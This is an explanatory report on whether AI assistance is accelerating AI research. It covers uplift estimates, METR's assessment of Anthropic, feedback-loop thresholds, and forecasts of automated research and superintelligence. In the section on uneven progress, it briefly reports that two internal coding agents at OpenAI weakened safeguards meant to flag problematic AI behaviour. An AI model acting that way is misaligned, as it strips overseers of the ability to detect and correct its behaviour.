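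The disagreement is largely about how much labour contributes to research compared with compute. Under Ho and Whitfill's assumption that labour accounts for a third of research effort, researchers who work four times faster raise the total by the cube root of four, or about 1.6 times. Doubling the total takes an eightfold uplift, and a 40-fold uplift would raise it about 3.4 times. A doubling would take a 40-fold uplift if labour's share were about 19%, and a fivefold uplift if it were about 43%. This assumes that progress is proportional to research effort and that the shares stay the same as uplift grows, which is doubtful for gains as large as 40-fold.

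A real fourfold uplift would therefore fit reasonably well with Anthropic's belief in August that its research had not yet doubled in speed. A smaller uplift would fit too, so the August statement doesn't show whether the staff's estimates were right.

Cunningham and colleagues use uplift to test whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. By the estimates they use, raising the score by one point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort. Each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive for progress to continue at the same pace, and more than that for it to accelerate.

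Cunningham and colleagues calculate from engineers' reported uplift that each point has added only about 9% since coding agents came out. That makes the feedback loop about 60% as strong as it would need to be, or less if the engineers overestimate their uplift. But the return from each point seems to be rising, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it could cross the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues also write that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, but they cite the same calculation, so this isn't separate evidence.

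### What uneven progress means for full automation

An average success rate can double while performance on the hardest tasks barely changes. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe AI as strongest in work with clear goals and quick feedback, and their newest models still have surprising gaps elsewhere. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues find the same pattern in recent system cards, where the models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem but rarely solve complex debugging problems.

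As AI takes over the easier tasks, people spend more of their time on the rest, and those tasks increasingly determine how fast research goes. OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, and staff have many more ideas for projects than the company can pursue. Full automation would require AI to review the code and choose the projects too, so the 25% for serving code and the 20% for moments when a researcher chose well are better indicators of how far away it is than the 80% for code.

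A moderate failure rate also makes long projects hard to finish. Suppose a week's work consists of ten tasks of two to four hours each, and an agent completes each one without help 46% of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets through all ten about once in 2,400 attempts. But if it can tell when it has failed and try each task up to five times, its chance of finishing the project rises to about 62%. So a fairly unreliable agent may be able to work alone for a long time if it can check its own results. Retrying helps much less when checking is difficult or when the agent fails for the same reason each time.

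Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research substantially even if it never learns to choose good problems. Most progress, on its account, comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. A person who only sets directions can oversee far more of this work than one who also writes the code. This argument is plausible, but if people still have to set directions and check results, and those tasks made up 10% of the original work, the speedup can be at most tenfold.

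AI systems may also learn research judgement after failing at it for a while, as they did with explaining jokes. Anthropic considers this possible and cites the results on choosing the next step. Those results compare two models only five months apart and cover only decisions within a single session, so they are weak evidence about when AI could run a whole research programme.

A company might need people even for tasks that its agents can complete. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. If OpenAI can't rely on other AI systems to catch such changes, the need for human review will limit how much research it can safely hand over to agents.

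## Whether AI progress has sped up

If AI systems are doing more of the research, the resulting models should be improving faster. Checking this requires a single scale of ability that covers several years. No single test can provide one, because early models fail nearly every question on a hard test and later models pass nearly every question on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests that overlap in time, and uses models' results to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. Examiners can similarly compare pupils who took different exams, as long as enough other pupils took both.

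On this index, progress sped up before AI agents could have helped much. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. In a comment on an AI alignment research forum, Popst points out that the speedup came at least 18 months before AI was useful enough to speed up researchers at the leading companies. Something else must have caused it, most likely the new post-training methods that companies were then starting to use on a large scale.

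The open question is whether progress sped up a second time, from late 2025, and whether AI assistance was the reason.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

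METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes models that the company never released. It also knew the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls that date one of the most useful in the assessment, because a model can help with research inside the company while the public still knows only its predecessor. METR did not try the unreleased models itself and relied on records and interviews.

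It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Almost all of that period came after the 2024 speed-up, so the new doubling would come on top of the old one. The table gives the main estimates as multiples of the earlier pace.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
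| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of which models to include, and it depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because an index has no natural unit. The further the hardest tests are above the middling ones, the more a model has improved when it starts to pass them. Changing the assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

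METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so part of the later rise would be only a correction. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller than it is. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look fast.

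The unreleased models help to distinguish a lasting change from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise at its old rate. A step like that could come from one good idea or one unusually large training run. Adding the newer internal models raises the estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but the points no longer fit a single step. That makes them better evidence of a lasting change than one would expect from the small rise in the estimate, although they cover one company for one year.

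All of these figures come from well-specified tasks that a computer or another AI model can grade. They could be right even if progress has not sped up on work that is hard to define or judge. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks, which makes small differences between them hard to interpret.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms improve, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not what it covered. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's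 work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The published index scores are only part of METR's argument. The estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, so a reader could reasonably doubt that the pace has doubled. METR is more confident because of data that outsiders cannot inspect. Even with those data, its team was not unanimous, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

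In the private version of its August risk report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just under two, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public version's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true of that number, but "roughly two" would have told the public more. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

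The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about this level. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

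### The share sale

The assessment appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that the sale could be the largest of its kind ever. Investors can see models that help build better models as a lead that will grow, though the same models may worry regulators. Even before the assessment, some people suspected that Anthropic's warnings about AI were a way of advertising it. Scherer (2026), in *Block the IPO*, mentions the possibility of a "stealth marketing campaign" without arguing for it, and opposes the sale mainly on the grounds that the company's financial figures are unreliable.

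Anthropic influenced what the public learned and when. It invited METR, could refuse individual requests for data and decided what to redact. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR depends on companies for access and disclosed that criticising redactions might reduce that access in future. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

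METR took no payment apart from free use of AI models, and it kept control of its methods and conclusions. It also gave a higher estimate than Anthropic had stated publicly three months earlier, and criticised the company for that statement. If Anthropic had wanted to impress investors, it is unlikely to have chosen to understate its own acceleration in August. The share sale is a good reason to want the removed evidence published, but it isn't evidence of any particular error in the estimate.

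### Compute, new methods or AI assistance

Training compute is the obvious alternative explanation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. This growth produces a large part of ordinary progress, but it can't cause an acceleration unless the growth itself speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd raised the possibility that Mythos Preview used an unusually large increase in compute. METR, which had Anthropic's compute figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up.

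Reinforcement learning is harder to rule out from public information. Popst suggests that progress may be temporarily faster because companies are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point. Suppose a company's total training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% in the first year and to 50% in the second. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 45-fold in the first year and about 22-fold in the second. After that, the share can at most double, so growth soon falls back to 4.5-fold a year. Ability could therefore rise unusually fast for two years even if total compute grew at its normal rate and AI did none of the research.

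This explanation fits the 2024 speed-up well. It is less convincing for the later one, because METR compares the past year with a period when companies were already expanding reinforcement learning quickly. To explain a further doubling, reinforcement learning would have had to contribute even more from late 2025 than it did at first. METR saw separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used in each, so it had the data to test this, but Anthropic removed the details.

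It tentatively judged that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace has doubled, AI assistance would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it the company would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. If the pace has risen only 1.3-fold, AI's contribution would equal about a quarter of the old pace.

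The interviews are evidence that AI contributed to the speed-up, but they don't establish how much. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that coding a single idea used to take up to two days, so colleagues left some experiments undone. With AI's help, they now test far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, even though they could see data the public can't.

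METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration comes mainly from people who get more done with AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If so, the shortage of experimental compute that Ho and Whitfill warned about has not yet stopped this kind of progress. But their warning concerned millions of automated researchers, far more than the number of people now working faster with AI.

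### Longer tasks and higher revenue

Another widely used measure, the time horizon, also suggests that AI progress has sped up. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced it in 2025 as the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the systems' success against the time people needed. From 2019 on, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. For recent models it has doubled every three or four months, which is eight- to sixteenfold growth a year.

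This doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole has become several times faster. A horizon of ten hours means the system fails at half of the ten-hour tasks, and the tasks are mostly self-contained, with a clear goal and automatic scoring. Real work of the same length often requires knowledge of a particular company or codebase. The estimate also depends on fewer tasks as models improve, because the models solve nearly all but the longest ones.

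The horizon can accelerate while the underlying improvement stays steady. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. If that chance falls from 40% to 30%, 20% and then 10%, the horizon goes from 1.4 hours to 1.9, 3.1 and 6.6. Each step removes ten percentage points, but the first raises the horizon by less than half and the last more than doubles it. Reducing the chance from 10% to 1% would bring the horizon to 69 hours. The gain is real, because an agent that can finish much longer tasks is more useful, but a shorter doubling time may reflect this arithmetic rather than faster research.

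METR's newer tests of public models have the same problem. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

Revenue differs from benchmark scores as a measure because it reflects what customers find useful enough to pay for. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year, and Anthropic's grew about tenfold from a smaller base.

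The growth rate of a total can rise even when the growth rate of each part is constant. In a simplified example, one company has revenue of 10 that grows 3.5-fold every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold. Their combined revenue goes from 11 to 45, then to about 223 and about 1,429, so its yearly growth rises from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold to 6.4-fold. The same can happen to any series that follows the best model in the world, if the lead passes from a company that improves slowly to one that improves quickly. METR's estimate avoids this problem because it follows a single company.

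### How much uplift a doubled pace implies

Cotra uses METR's finding to estimate how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times.

Cunningham and colleagues' figures give a slightly higher one. They estimate that a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute or algorithmic efficiency raises the Epoch index by about 6.5 points. Tripling algorithmic efficiency each year then adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, and increasing compute 4.5-fold adds 6.5 × ln 4.5, or about 10. The total of 17 points a year is close to the 15 that Epoch AI measured after 2024. If compute still added 10 points, algorithms would have to add 24 to double the total to 34, about 3.4 times as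 much as before.

Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the uplift must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty about the pace of progress and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times, which requires an uplift of four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep rising to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift needed is roughly ten times.

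In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff voting with emoji reactions said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the figure she calculated. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people's speed at their own work may not be what Cotra's figure measures. The match also depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, the same speed-up in algorithms requires an 8- to 27-fold uplift even before the easy ideas run out. In that case, either staff underestimate how much AI helps them, which would be unusual for such surveys, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

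The October figures also bear on the disagreement over how much uplift it takes to double the pace. Anthropic's April estimate implied about 40-fold, and Redwood Research guessed fivefold. By October the pace had apparently doubled with a reported uplift of 12-fold. If that figure is even roughly right, Anthropic's April estimate overstated the uplift needed.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

A doubled pace could still be a one-time gain, or it could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and compute stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues tried to tell which when they compared the 15% gain in research productivity needed per index point with the 9% seen so far. To find the threshold, they multiply three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

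*r* × *ε* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the returns to research effort, *ε* (epsilon) is the proportional gain in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, and 6.5 converts algorithmic efficiency into index points, as before. With *r* equal to 1, the condition becomes

*ε* > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress at Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made the company's research about 15% more productive.

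Nobody has measured *ε* directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when the benefit of AI for engineers was not clearly above zero. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, the average gain per point is

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

A fourfold uplift over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to rise almost twelvefold. Even 9% is a generous estimate, because the fourfold figure comes from a staff survey and because research also needs compute. If labour accounts for half of research effort, a fourfold uplift only doubles the total, and the gain is about 4% per point. Kwa (2026) calculates from Anthropic's code output that uplift is more than twofold, but others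 at METR dispute this. A twofold uplift would also give about 4% per point, even if research needed only labour.

The threshold is no more certain than the estimate, because it depends on *r*, which depends on how fast algorithms and research inputs have been growing. The table shows the gain per point needed under different assumptions.

| Algorithms improve each year | Research inputs grow each year | *r* | Gain needed per index point |
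|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3-fold | 5-fold | 0.7 | 23% |

With the highest published estimate of algorithmic progress, the threshold falls to 7%, and the 9% is already above it. The threshold rises if research inputs have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which could well be the case because companies now spend so much more on running AI systems for research. The figure of 6.5 also comes from the effect of training compute. If better algorithms help less when compute stays fixed, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the threshold is higher still.

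Cunningham and colleagues estimate *ε* in another way and get a lower answer. A better model contributes to research through the AI labour that a company uses, so *ε* should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, multiplied by a number for the value of better models relative to more copies. Combining two separate studies of much older models puts this number at 0.15 to 0.3, which may be badly out of date. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI systems to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it could not reach it at all. No company publishes the share, but it may no longer be small. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI per day in October at list prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

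Later data could raise or lower the 9% gain per point. Taken at face value, the October polls suggest that uplift at Anthropic tripled from 4 to 12 in about seven months. If its best internal models improved at 30 points a year, twice the pace of 15, they would have gained about 17 points, and the gain per point would be ln 3 / 17, or about 6%. If they gained only seven points, it would be just above 15%. The uplift reports may therefore sound dramatic simply because the models have improved so much, and not because each improvement helps research more than the last. Anthropic could show which explanation is right by publishing its internal models' index scores alongside repeated surveys that ask the same question.

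METR's finding and the 9% can both be right, because a feedback loop can speed up progress without sustaining itself. Suppose the loop is half as strong as it would need to be. Each gain in ability then leads to a further gain half as large, which leads to another half as large again, and

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

In this model, as long as labour and compute keep growing as before, progress eventually settles at twice the pace it would have without the loop. With a loop at 60% of the threshold strength (9% against 15%), it settles at 2.5 times. A doubling is therefore roughly what to expect from a loop still below the threshold. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubling early on, and two periods are too few to tell the difference.

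Data from a third period would help more. If Anthropic's pace levels off at about twice the old pace while its staff and compute grow normally, the loop is probably below the threshold. If the pace keeps rising and neither staff nor compute grows faster than before, the loop is getting stronger or has already crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues would also like a randomised trial of how much extra capability adds to productivity. A company could run one by giving its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to others, then comparing how much each group achieves.

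## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasters try to predict two things about self-improving AI: when AI systems will be able to take over AI research, and how fast progress will be afterwards. Most published dates are predictions of the first. Forecasters can already check those dates against events, since AI does part of the research now, but nobody has seen what happens after full automation. A good record on dates therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is right about speed.

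### Davidson's two models

In a model published in 2023, Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs to AI that could do all of them. Cunningham and colleagues count the model among the founding works in the economics of recursive self-improvement.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson used comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to do everything people can do, then estimated how much less it would need to do a fifth of those tasks. Takeoff is the time developers take to get from the lower level to the higher one. If the higher level is 10,000 times the lower, takeoff lasts four years when effective compute grows tenfold a year, and two years when it grows a hundredfold a year because AI does more of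 the research.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. The forecasting group AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the same model predicts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier. Faster growth would presumably shorten the takeoff too, but nobody can check how long the takeoff lasts until it is over.

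In a 2025 paper, Davidson and Houlden assumed that AI research was fully automated and estimated how fast progress would then be. They simulated progress from better software alone, varying the initial speed-up, the returns to research effort and how much further software could improve. They estimated about a 60% chance that one year would bring more than three years of progress at the recent pace, and about a 20% chance that it would bring more than ten. They take a software intelligence explosion seriously, but considered the extreme version unlikely. No event since has tested these estimates.

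### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known forecast of a takeoff in months is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by December, about nine months later. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman coder as an AI that gets as much done as a company's whole coding staff would if each of them were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

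The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later. A median can fall after the most likely year because such an event can come decades later than that year but only a few years earlier. Many readers missed this, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to explain it.

They got the nine months by listing milestones between the superhuman coder and superintelligence and estimating how long people would need to get from each to the next without AI's help. They then shortened each step according to how much AI would speed up research by then. In their calculation, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before.

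In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would start later than in the scenario and last longer, taking about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

A second check, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70–90% and compared the scenario's account of 2026 with events:

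| Subject | In the scenario, by mid-2026 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | AI automates much of it | Largely as described |
| China | The government merges the country's AI projects and puts great effort into getting compute | No sign of this |
| Chinese models | About six months behind | About four months behind on the Epoch index, possibly more |
| Security | The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet secure themselves against their own AI agents |
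| Public attention | Rises sharply | No rise in the survey used, the largest error |

Revenue grew faster than in the scenario. The scenario's largest AI company has annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic's actual annualized revenue was around $65 billion (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

The average obscures the fact that uplift was much further behind schedule than the other quantities, partly because the authors had come to think AI was less useful to researchers in 2025 than they had assumed. A nine-month takeoff depends on uplift far more than on revenue or public attention.

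### Later, then sooner

The authors have changed their forecasts several times since then. They use three milestones besides the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

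| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 (Lifland's median) |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median), mid-2032 (Lifland's) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 (all the authors) |

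The delay in December 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model rather than new evidence. With median settings, the old model could give a superhuman coder as early as January 2027, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before that point. The old estimate was too high because the model left out the rising difficulty of finding new ideas and contained an error that made early AI systems look too useful. Another year came from counting experimental compute, which the old model ignored. Sceptics of a fast takeoff stress experimental compute and the rising difficulty of new ideas most.

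The new model also gave a lower probability of a fast takeoff. It centres on research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from them. In the median case, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and only 17% were at least as aggressive as the old model. Lifland, a co-author of the best-known "months" scenario, then adjusted for factors that the model leaves out, such as AI that helps to make chips. He put the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year at 30%, and within three years at 60%.

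AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again in spring. The project's model still relied mainly on METR's time horizon, and nobody knows how long a horizon an AI system would need to replace a coding staff. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR objects that a single setting in the project's model, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight settings instead of 33.

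In August the group switched mainly to uplift, which is easier to interpret. In the simplest version, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that coders at AI companies worked twice as fast with AI, that the doubling time was five months, and that a company could do without human coders at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

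5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

and leads to about May 2028. If uplift had already been 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the same calculation would take 13 months. The result depends on a number that companies mostly learn by asking their employees. The August model also began to count the time needed to train new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speed-up that comes five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

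By extending recent trends linearly or exponentially, they estimated that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the model's simulations that match the speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027, or somewhat later if the simulations also had to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

The model gave this result such a low probability that there is reason to doubt the model, the measurement or both. The group looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion, so the February date comes from a model that had just mispredicted a closely related quantity. The simple extrapolations avoid that problem, but they rely on the same few data points from one company. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, and AI's share of that would be well below 1.7.

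### Panels, surveys and interviews

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, gave 8%. Unlike most surveys, this one asked about acceleration directly, so METR's later finding partly tests the forecasts. Scores on the Epoch index rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so if scores are rising twice as fast, effective compute is growing about twice as fast. If METR's estimate is right and holds beyond Anthropic, progress was already halfway from the old pace to triple that pace by October 2026, and the superforecasters' 8% now looks too low.

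Todd finds the same tendency in other forecasts from the past two years. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

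Todd also often predicted slower progress than occurred. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September of that year. Todd had assumed that progress, which had been faster since 2024, would slow partway back to the older trend, but it didn't.

This record is a good reason to give more weight to forecasters who expected fast progress in mathematics and programming. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the economy, where most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

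Researchers' reasons are easier to see in interviews. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over more and more of the research. Events since then fit the first part. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen people distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and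 a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell them apart.

Company and university researchers may disagree for several reasons. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, and the companies want to impress investors. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and some said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation or funding.

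The sample can't show how common these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 agreed. Ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues also didn't collect probabilities or dates that could be checked against later events.

### Company targets

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It judges that it met its first target, a "research intern", on time in September 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028.

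Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, meaning systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but describes it as unlikely to come true and calls for more precision, including intermediate predictions that people could check. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led only about a quarter of its research and development in August 2026, so progress from there would have to be very fast for the prediction to come true.

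Company leaders have an interest in sounding confident, and they set targets partly to motivate staff and attract money. Even so, Todd finds that their forecasts were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. None of these targets specifies how fast progress would be after the company reached it.

### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Several people published new estimates in November 2026. The table lists them with Clark's figure.

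| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | Within a year | About a third |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
| Clark | AI that can build its own successor | By the end of 2028 | 60% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
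| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |

Christiano's figure comes from an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, and it assumes that AI developers don't slow down. Although he was long the leading gradualist, his estimate is consistent with that view, because progress can be gradual enough to be noticed in advance and still reach superintelligence within a year.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that timelines should have shortened but thinks some people are overreacting. He sees many of the revisions as overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. He adds that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can move a milestone by years. Several of these estimates rest on the same METR assessment of one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were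 independent.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) describes largely accepting METR's findings at first, then growing more doubtful. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a main cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling experimental compute from its usual level would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, even without any help from AI.

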